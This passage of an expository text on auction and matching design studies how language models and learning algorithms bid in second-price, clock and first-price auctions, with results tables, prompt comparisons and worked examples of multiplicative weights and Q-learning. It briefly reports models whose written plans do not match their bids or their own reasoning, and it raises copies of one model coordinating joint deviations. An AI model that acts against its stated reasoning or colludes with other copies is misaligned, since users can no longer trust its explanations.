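In the ordinary version, the models submitted complete lists of four schools. Zhu and colleagues counted the share of the six pairs in each list that were in the wrong order, which averaged 6 per cent for Claude, 8 per cent for Gemini, 1 per cent for GPT-4o and 3 per cent for Gemma. In the other version, students were asked one at a time whether a particular school was their favourite among those left. A student who said yes got the school at once.

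On the first measure, the step-by-step version had no errors at all, but this result means nothing. Suppose a student prefers Lake to Hill but says that Hill is their favourite. They receive Hill and leave, and the record contains one school and therefore no pair to check. The scoring program counts such a case as zero errors. Zhu and colleagues went back to the individual answers:

| Model | Decisions | Wrong decisions |
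|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 194 | 16 (8.2%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 179 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 188 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 210 | 3 (1.4%) |

These percentages are shares of decisions, while the earlier ones are shares of pairs, so comparing them does not show how much the step-by-step version helped. Gemini still stands out because it made the most mistakes with lists and none with questions.

In 13 of its 16 mistakes, Claude turned down its top-ranked school. People in Bó and Hakimov's experiment tended to make the opposite mistake, taking an object when they should have waited. The instructions may have contributed to Claude's mistakes, because they said a school would remain available after a refusal, although another student could take it before the next question. A model that took the instructions literally had less reason to treat a refusal as risky.

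Newer models also do well with ranked lists, though better in some mechanisms than in others. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested GPT-5.2, with its extended reasoning turned off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a setting with five applicants who had full information about everyone's preferences. Under deferred acceptance, the models ranked truthfully far more often than people in a comparable experiment, of whom 45 to 55 per cent did so.

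Top trading cycles did not always produce more truthful lists than a variant of deferred acceptance that is not strategy-proof. It also gave an efficient result in fewer than half of the trials in some conditions that described the market as one for jobs, while serial dictatorship with lists did so in at least 99 per cent of trials under every condition. Top trading cycles is always efficient if everyone ranks truthfully, so these failures are evidence of false lists.

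### Texts that help and texts that hurt

Many organisers cannot replace a sealed-bid auction with a clock auction, so Zhu and colleagues tested twenty texts that changed only the instructions. The table shows the average distance between bid and value across the four models for eight of these texts. The starting points differ slightly because the comparison groups differ.

| Added text | Error without it | Error with it |
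|---|---|---|
| Payoff tree: the two possible results of a bid | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| Safety statement: what the bid does and doesn't affect | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| All bidders are rational and know it | $3.16 | $2.13 |
| Consider the worst case for each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 (not significant) |
| Menu description | $3.20 | $3.55 (not significant) |
| What will the others bid? | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| What do the others expect you to bid? | $3.16 | $3.87 (not significant) |
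| You dislike risk | $3.20 | $4.71 |

The safety statement read, "Your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay." The payoff tree set out two outcomes, winning and paying the second-highest bid or losing and paying nothing, and added much the same sentence. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of laying out the cases from the effect of the sentence. The payoff tree, a few lines of text, reduced the average difference between bid and value about 70 per cent as much as the clock did.

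A version of the safety statement for matching worked even better. When told that rejections "only redirect, never eliminate", the models ordered 0.2 per cent of pairs wrongly, down from 4.2 per cent. The payoff tree for matching reduced the error rate to 1.7 per cent.

The worst-case text had little effect, although it resembles one half of Li's comparison. This may be because the models mostly bid too low, and thinking about worst cases only discourages bidding too high. For a bidder with a value of $10, every bid up to $10 has the same worst result, a profit of zero, while any higher bid risks a loss. The bidder therefore has a reason to avoid bidding above $10 but no reason to prefer $10 to $6. Claude, the only model that often bid too high, improved with this text, while GPT-4o and Gemini got worse.

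The menu description did nothing for the older models, just as it did nothing for people in the auction that Gonczarowski and colleagues ran.

Prompts about rivals made bids worse on average. A model that treats a second-price auction like a first-price one, where guessing rivals' bids helps, will guess more and bid lower if asked to think about its rivals. In matching, the question about what others expect raised the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 4.2 to 9.1 per cent overall, and from 2.6 to 14.3 per cent for Gemma. Asking the models to think one rejection ahead raised the overall share to 7.8 per cent, with most of the increase in GPT-4o and Gemma.

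The common-rationality prompt is the exception among the prompts about other bidders. It also included a question about whether there was a strategy that all rational bidders would settle on, which is close to a hint that one exists.

Zhu and colleagues chose the payoff tree and the safety statement as main comparisons, and each effect is significant when tested alone. After a correction for testing twenty texts, both just miss the 5 per cent threshold. About 40 per cent of the written plans for sealed bids are exact copies of one another, because a model given the same value and the same text often repeats itself. The data therefore contain fewer independent observations than bids.

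### What the models wrote before they bid

The models' mistakes were usually already in their plans. When a plan named a dollar amount, the bid almost always matched it, with an average gap of 28 to 82 cents depending on the model.

The most common plan was to bid as if winners of the second-price auction paid their own bids. With a value of $34, GPT-4o wrote, "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win", and bid $33.90. Bidding 10 cents below value costs almost nothing. Gemini, with a value of $17, described half its value as a good starting point and bid $8.50. Against two truthful rivals, such a bid gives up a profitable win in about 8 per cent of auctions.

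GPT-4o used much the same plan under all three payment rules. It proposed bidding below value in 66 per cent of its plans for first-price auctions, 68 per cent for second-price and 60 per cent for third-price, and its average bid was between 82 and 88 per cent of its value in all three. In theory, it should have bid two-thirds of its value in first-price auctions, its full value in second-price and twice its value in third-price. Kagel and Levin's subjects overbid, but they did adjust to the payment rule. Like GPT-4o, Gemini kept the same plan across the three rules, while Claude's plans were mixed.

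The models' bids improved without a matching improvement in their explanations. None of the 600 plans written after the safety statement repeated its point that the bid decides only whether the bidder wins. The payoff tree cut the average error by more than half, but the share of plans that mentioned the second-price rule stayed at 33 per cent. With the worst-case text, the share of plans that discussed worst cases rose from 2 to 43 per cent, but bids hardly changed.

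In the clock auction, Claude dropped out an average of 27 cents from its value when its plan stated the rule of leaving at one's value, and 43 cents from it when the plan didn't, so it did nearly as well without stating the rule.

This evidence is limited because the plans were only about 70 words long and Zhu and colleagues scored them by searching for key phrases. A second language model that read a sample of the plans agreed only moderately with the resulting labels. A short plan also may not reflect the computation that produced the bid. The finding still suggests that judging a bidding agent by its explanation is risky, because a plan that sounds more careful may come with the same bid or a worse one.

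In other settings, models' bids may not even match their plans. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) tests small reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, in auctions where winners pay their own bid. The models received an estimated chance of winning for each possible bid and had to choose the most profitable bid. They sometimes chose a different bid from the one their own working ranked first, and their wrong answers tended towards the highest bid available.

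### Newer models

An earlier draft of *Engineering Simplicity* opened by stating that language models cannot reliably bid their true value in a second-price auction. The September 2026 version limits its claims to the models it names, and its appendix shows why. Zhu and colleagues gave the same sealed-bid auctions to Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Under the standard wording, the average error across the four models was 3 cents, which left almost no error for the payoff tree or the safety statement to correct.

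A formal argument that truthful bidding is dominant was the main content of 55 per cent of GPT-5's plans, 43 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5's, 36 per cent of GPT-5 mini's and 12 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Among the older models, the share never exceeded 1.2 per cent. Whenever GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini wrote such an argument, its bid had no error.

The menu description led two of the four models to bid further from their true values. It defines a "price to win" as the highest bid among the other players, and says that anyone who bids above it will "win the item and pay this price". This is the same rule without the words "second-highest bid". Claude Sonnet 5 went from exactly truthful bids to an average error of $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from 12 cents to $2.24. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected.

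In 145 plans, most written after the menu description, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly derived the best bid for the wrong auction, a first-price auction, where the best bid with three bidders is two-thirds of the value. For an average value of $24.50, that bid is about $8 too low, close to the error that Zhu and colleagues measured. A similar menu text seems to have misled some people in the same way without changing their bids much, but a model that follows its derivation exactly repeats the mistake in every bid.

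Truthfulness also depended on the model in a smaller study. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally? (2026)*, Llama 4 Scout won a strategy-proof auction by bidding exactly its value in 30 of 30 trials, while the older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in 1 of 30. Llama 4 Scout bid 90 every time, so its 30 trials amount to one question repeated. An early run had made it look less truthful than it was because the scoring program recorded the first number in each reply as the bid, and that number was often part of the reasoning.

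The closest test of models released in 2026 uses a market without a dominant strategy. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' experiments, three buyers and three sellers each name a price once. The highest bidder is matched with the seller asking the least, and they trade at the midpoint of their prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. A seller who expects a high bid gains by asking for more than their cost, so asking for exactly their cost is not a dominant strategy. When the models learned only how the participants' values and costs ranked, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved about 95 per cent of the possible gains from trade and Grok 4.7 about 97 per cent. When they also learned the exact amounts, they demanded better prices, many trades failed, and the figures fell to 64 and 62 per cent.

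These models change their prices when the rules reward it, so their pricing behaviour is weak evidence of how they would bid in a second-price auction. GPT-5-mini also had trouble in auctions without a dominant strategy. When the item was worth the same unknown amount to everyone, its errors were 15 per cent under second-price rules and 30 per cent under first-price rules, compared with almost zero when it knew its own value.

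### What obviousness is worth to a truthful bidder

Li's argument for clock auctions assumes bidders who cannot reason case by case. A model that writes out the proof of dominance before it bids does not need the clock to find its dominant strategy. The clock also requires more calls to the model. With steps of 50 cents and a value of $40, a bidder has to decide about 80 times whether to stay, and each decision is a separate call, whereas a sealed bid takes one call. The extra steps can also go wrong, as GPT-5-mini's failure to complete the clock auction shows.

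Obviousness might still protect a capable model against misreading the rules, as Claude Sonnet 5 did when a few words were removed from the description. In a clock auction, the displayed price is the price the bidder would pay, so the bidder has less reason to shade its bid as it would in a first-price auction. The protection is incomplete, however. Claude Sonnet 5's sealed bids under the standard wording exactly matched its value, but its clock exits were off by an average of 49 cents, about one step, when the instructions described independent values, and by $2.12 when they described affiliated values. A designer who expects models to bid should therefore test the actual instructions on them, whatever the auction format.

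Obviousness may matter more for cheaper models, which an owner might choose to save money. The clock nearly eliminated Gemma's average underbidding of $5.30. It did not help Llama-3-8B, which seldom produced a usable clock bid, so the format seems to help models of middling ability most. A safety statement or payoff tree also helps these models, at almost no cost.

Li's second theorem holds however well the bidder reasons. In a sealed-bid auction, GPT-5 cannot see whether the auctioneer has invented a rival bid, and if it expects that trick, it should bid less than its value. In a clock auction, its best choice is the same whether or not it expects the trick.

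Protection against joint deviations also does not depend on the bidders' ability, and copies of one model acting for different owners might find a joint plan more easily than strangers would. When a single item is sold, the clock auction has no advantage over the second-price auction in this respect. Joint deviations matter in mechanisms such as the pivotal one in the playground example, where a model that can prove that honesty is dominant for each supporter alone can also work out that supporters gain by lying together.

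## Learning algorithms as bidders

Many programs that bid for online advertising space try different bids, record what each one earns and come to favour the bids that have earned the most. Unlike language models, which read an auction's rules before they bid, these programs do not reason about the rules. An advertiser may compete in thousands of auctions a day, so its program gets far more practice than any laboratory subject, but this practice does not always lead to truthful bids in a second-price auction.

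### Minimizing regret

A bidder's regret after a series of auctions is the gap between what the best single bid would have earned against the same rival bids and what the bidder actually earned. A regret-minimizing algorithm brings the average regret per auction down towards zero. Denis Nekipelov and co-authors found that advertisers' bids on the search engine Bing were consistent with such algorithms. One of the best known, multiplicative weights, works like this:

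1. Give every possible bid a weight of 1.
2. Draw a bid at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. After the auction, work out what each possible bid would have earned against the rival's actual bid. Raise its weight by, say, 10 per cent for every dollar.
4. Return to step 2.

Suppose Nora values an item at $4 and Sam values it at $2, and both use this algorithm in repeated second-price auctions. Bids are whole dollars, neither program bids above its owner's value, and a coin toss settles ties. The table shows the weights after each of three rounds.

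| Round | Nora's bid | Sam's bid | Nora's weights on $0, $1, $2, $3, $4 | Sam's weights on $0, $1, $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $1 | 1.00, 1.15, 1.30, 1.30, 1.30 | 1.10, 1.20, 1.20 |
| 2 | $1 | $2 | 1.00, 1.15, 1.43, 1.56, 1.56 | 1.10, 1.26, 1.32 |
| 3 | $3 | $2 | 1.00, 1.15, 1.57, 1.87, 1.87 | 1.10, 1.26, 1.32 |

In round 2, Sam wins at a price of $1 and earns $1. A bid of $1 would have tied and earned 50 cents on average, and a bid of $0 would have lost. The weight on $2 therefore rises by 10 per cent, the weight on $1 rises by 5 per cent, and the weight on $0 does not change. In round 3, none of Sam's weights change, because every bid Sam's program can make loses to a bid of $3.

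Nora's program bids $3 or $4 more and more often, and the same thing happens each time. Sam's program bids $2 at least a third of the time, and each time Nora's low bids lose more weight relative to her high ones. Once her program has stopped making low bids, Sam's weights stop changing. If Sam's weights stopped at their round 3 values, his average bid would be $1.06, and Nora would pay about that much instead of $2.

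Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, prove that this pattern holds generally for two bidders with different, fixed values. In the long run, the bidder with the higher value always wins but pays less on average than the rival's value. In a simulation with values of 1 and 0.5, the average price was about 0.27. Nora's program does not learn to bid truthfully either, because bids of $3 and $4 earn the same against every bid Sam can make. Both programs have almost no regret, because the truthful bid would have earned them hardly any more.

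### When the truthful bid pulls ahead

Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, looked for conditions under which the losing bidder learns to bid its value. One condition is that the loser's algorithm adjusts much faster than the winner's, so that it gathers enough evidence before the winner stops making low bids. If the two adjust at the same speed, the loser's average bid stays below its value however long they play.

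Zhe Feng and co-authors showed that some learning algorithms converge to truthful bids in second-price auctions when every bidder's value is redrawn in each round. A bidder then faces weak rivals in some rounds and strong ones in others, so bidding below its value sometimes loses an auction it could have won at a profit.

When values stay fixed, the seller can create variety by occasionally offering the item at a random price. Suppose that in one auction out of 100, the seller picks Nora or Sam at random and offers the item at 50 cents, $1.50, $2.50 or $3.50, each equally likely. The chosen bidder buys if their bid is above the price. When Sam is offered the item at $1.50, a $2 bid earns 50 cents and a $1 bid earns nothing. This gives the $2 bid an average advantage of about a sixteenth of a cent per auction. After 100,000 auctions, that advantage alone has multiplied the ratio of the weight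 on $2 to the weight on $1 by about 500.

Aggarwal and colleagues prove that algorithms of this type converge to truthful bids in any auction where the truthful bid is strictly better than every other bid in every case. They also show that mixing a small share of such an auction into a second-price auction is enough for convergence. The random offers cost the seller some revenue, so the seller does better to stop them once the algorithms have learned. If the seller uses one fixed auction for T rounds, the shortfall from the truthful second-price revenue grows roughly as T to the power of 3/4. With a single switch to the plain second-price auction, it grows roughly as the square root of T. For a million auctions, these figures are about 32,000 and 1,000, before multiplying by constants that depend on the setting.

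### Q-learning in first-price and second-price auctions

Other algorithms learn only from the bid they actually made. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, studied one called Q-learning. It keeps an estimate Q(b), for every bid b, of the present and future profit from making that bid. Most of the time it makes the bid with the highest estimate, and occasionally it tries one at random. After earning a profit r, it updates the estimate for the bid it used:

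new Q(b) = 0.95 × old Q(b) + 0.05 × (r + 0.99 × highest Q).

All the estimates start at 100, more than any bid can earn. If a bid of 0.30 loses, its estimate drops to 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 99 = 99.95. If a bid of 0.60 beats a rival's 0.50 in a second-price auction, it earns 0.50 and its estimate drops only to 99.975. The estimates for untried bids are still 100, so the program tries those bids next.

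Banchio and Skrzypacz had two such programs, each with a value of 1, choose among bids from 0.05 to 0.95. They ran each auction format 1,000 times, for a million rounds each. Standard theory predicts bids of 0.95 in both formats. The second-price auctions did converge to 0.95, but average revenue in the first-price auctions was 0.24.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested whether the results differ because only the second-price auction has a dominant strategy. They ran auctions without a dominant strategy, in which the winner pays a mixture of the two bids. The programs still bid competitively when the price was close to the losing bid, and revenue problems appeared only gradually as the winner's own bid counted for more of the price.

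Their simulations point instead to how the programs return to low bids. Suppose both bid 0.30 in a first-price auction, so that each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. One tries 0.35 and earns 0.65 per round. The other starts losing, experiments, and may land on 0.35 too. Each then earns only 0.325, less than its old estimate for 0.30, so both drift back. In a second-price auction, a program that outbids its rival pays the same whether it bids 0.35 or 0.90. It gains nothing by settling just above the rival's bid, so the two rarely meet again at a low bid.

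When the programs received the lowest bid that would have won, they could update every estimate after every round. Their estimates then reflected that a bid of 0.30 earns nothing against a bid of 0.35, and first-price bids rose to about 0.90. Google began giving bidders this information when it moved its display advertising auctions to the first-price format in 2019.

Later work suggests that the gap between the formats is much less general. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) finds that the low first-price bids depend on the starting values of the estimates. Rawat (2023), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, varied ten settings at once, and the March 2026 version reports average revenue of 0.819 in first-price and 0.813 in second-price auctions. Going from two bidders to four raised revenue by 21 per cent of the average, 28 times the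 effect of the format. With two bidders, the number that Banchio and Skrzypacz mainly used, Rawat estimates slightly higher revenue in the first-price auction. Updating every estimate at once lowered revenue on average, which casts doubt on it as a remedy.

Truthful bidding would have produced revenue of 1 in Rawat's second-price auctions, so Q-learners do not reliably learn it there either. The second-price auction did earn more with contextual bandits, which adjust their bids to the information they have in each round. For one of the two kinds of bandit Rawat tested, the difference was about a fifth of average revenue.

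Regret minimizers behave differently from Q-learners in first-price auctions. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that, for two bidders using any of a broad class of these algorithms, the price approaches the second-highest value if the bids settle into a stable pattern. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) extends the result to auctions with a minimum price. *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (2026) proves convergence without assuming a stable pattern, for algorithms that meet a stricter standard. Under that standard, replacing all bids of any one amount, such as $3, with another amount would have gained the bidder almost nothing.

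### Reporting a value to one's own agent

An advertiser who uses such a program chooses only what value to enter, and the program chooses the bids. Kolumbus and Nisan show that in repeated second-price auctions, entering the true value is not always best, even though the program then pursues the right goal.

Suppose Mia values an ad at 40 cents, her rival values it at 50 cents, and both use multiplicative weights. The rival has reported truthfully.

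| Mia's report | Second-price auctions | First-price auctions |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cents (true) | Loses, gains nothing | Loses, gains nothing |
| $1 | Wins at about 27 cents on average, gains 13 cents | Wins at about 50 cents, loses 10 cents |

In a single second-price auction against a bid of 50 cents, exaggerating her value would cost Mia 10 cents. Over many auctions, her report also changes what the rival's program learns. The program soon loses every auction, so its weights stop changing and it keeps making bids spread between zero and 50 cents. On average, Mia pays the mean of those bids.

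In the first-price auction, the winner's program saves money by lowering its bid whenever the rival bids low. If that bid drops below 50 cents, the rival's reported value, the rival's program can profit by bidding slightly more, so it keeps learning until the price is about 50 cents. The winner therefore pays roughly the second-highest reported value, and the people reporting to the programs are effectively in a second-price auction. Truthful reporting is then best for them, apart from a loss that vanishes over time, so the first-price auction has in effect gained the strategy-proofness that the second-price auction lost.

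Mia's gain depends on the rival's report. If the rival also exaggerated and entered 90 cents, the average price would exceed 40 cents and Mia would lose money. Kolumbus and Nisan find many equilibria among the users and no good reason to expect any particular one. They assume two bidders with fixed values, and they expect the seller to lose less in real markets with many advertisers.

The problem also arises outside auctions. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) includes a two-player game in which one player earns 2 by playing their dominant strategy but can earn close to 3.5 by misreporting to their own agent. A dominant strategy is best when the other side's behaviour is fixed, but here the other agent adapts to its opponent's play. Aggarwal and colleagues show that in auctions where bidding truthfully is strictly better, the long-run gain from misreporting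 to one's agent becomes negligible, because each agent learns to bid the value it was given whatever the other bidder reports.

### Advertisers with targets and budgets

The proof that truthful bidding is dominant assumes that bidders want to maximize profit. Many advertisers instead instruct their bidding programs to win as much value as possible while keeping a minimum return on spending. For example, if total value must be at least as high as total spending, a program that wins two ads worth $10 each can spend at most $20 on them.

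- **Rival bids of $4 and $12.** Truthful bids win only the first ad, for a value of $10. Bids of $13 win both for $16, which meets the target and doubles the value. Profit falls from $6 to $4, but the advertiser did not ask for profit.
- **Rival bids of $9 and $12.** Bids of $13 now win both ads for $21, which breaks the target. Truthful bids are better.

The right bid thus depends on the rivals, so no bid is dominant, even though each ad is sold in an ordinary second-price auction. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) notes that bidding one's value always maximizes profit in such auctions, but typically does not maximize value when the bidder has a return target. Profit on the first ad gives the program room to bid more on the second.

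A budget pushes bids the other way. A profit-seeking advertiser with $10 to spend might bid $10 for an ad worth that much, win it at $8, and then have too little left for a second ad, also worth $10, that sells for $3. Bidding $5 for each would have earned $7 instead of $2. If the second ad had cost $12, the truthful bids of $10 would have earned more.

Programs handle this by pacing. In one version Rawat simulates, a profit-seeking program bids its value divided by 1 + μ, and μ rises whenever it spends faster than planned. With a budget of $1,000 for 1,000 auctions and μ at 1, the program bids $5 for an ad worth $10. If it pays $3 in one auction instead of the planned $1, μ rises to about 1.07 and its next bid for a $10 ad is $4.84.

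In Rawat's simulations of bidders with budgets, first-price auctions earned more revenue than second-price auctions, the reverse of the result for contextual bandits. Rawat also cites a proof by Giannis Fikioris and Éva Tardos that regret minimizers with budgets achieve at least about 1/2.41 of the best possible total value in first-price auctions, but can do arbitrarily badly in second-price auctions. This total counts each bidder's value only up to their budget.

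Advertisers must also decide whether to report their true target. Their bidding programs may settle into any of several equilibria, so the same report can lead to different results. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) starts from a standard much like obvious dominance, which requires the worst equilibrium after a true report to be at least as good for the advertiser as the best equilibrium after a false one. It then proposes two weaker standards, one comparing the worst equilibria under each report and the other comparing the best.

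### Obviousness and informative feedback

Li argues that a clock auction spares its bidders from comparing bids case by case. Multiplicative weights makes that comparison after every round, and it works without any understanding of why one bid is better. But the comparison covers only the cases that have occurred. Once Nora's program always bids at least $3, bids of $1 and $2 earn Sam the same payoff in every later round.

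A clock auction would not supply the missing cases. If Sam's program picks an exit price before the clock starts, every exit price up to $2 earns nothing against a rival who stays beyond $2, just as in the sealed-bid auction. A program that learned separately whether to stay or leave at each price would also earn nothing in those cases. It may have less to learn from than in the sealed-bid auction, because if Sam leaves at $1 the auction ends and nobody finds out how long Nora would have stayed.

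A second-price auction with occasional random offers is no more obvious than the plain one, since bidders still submit one sealed bid before they know anything about their rivals. A person reading its rules would find the dominant strategy no easier to recognize, and probably harder. Learning programs find it because each bid below value eventually loses them profit.
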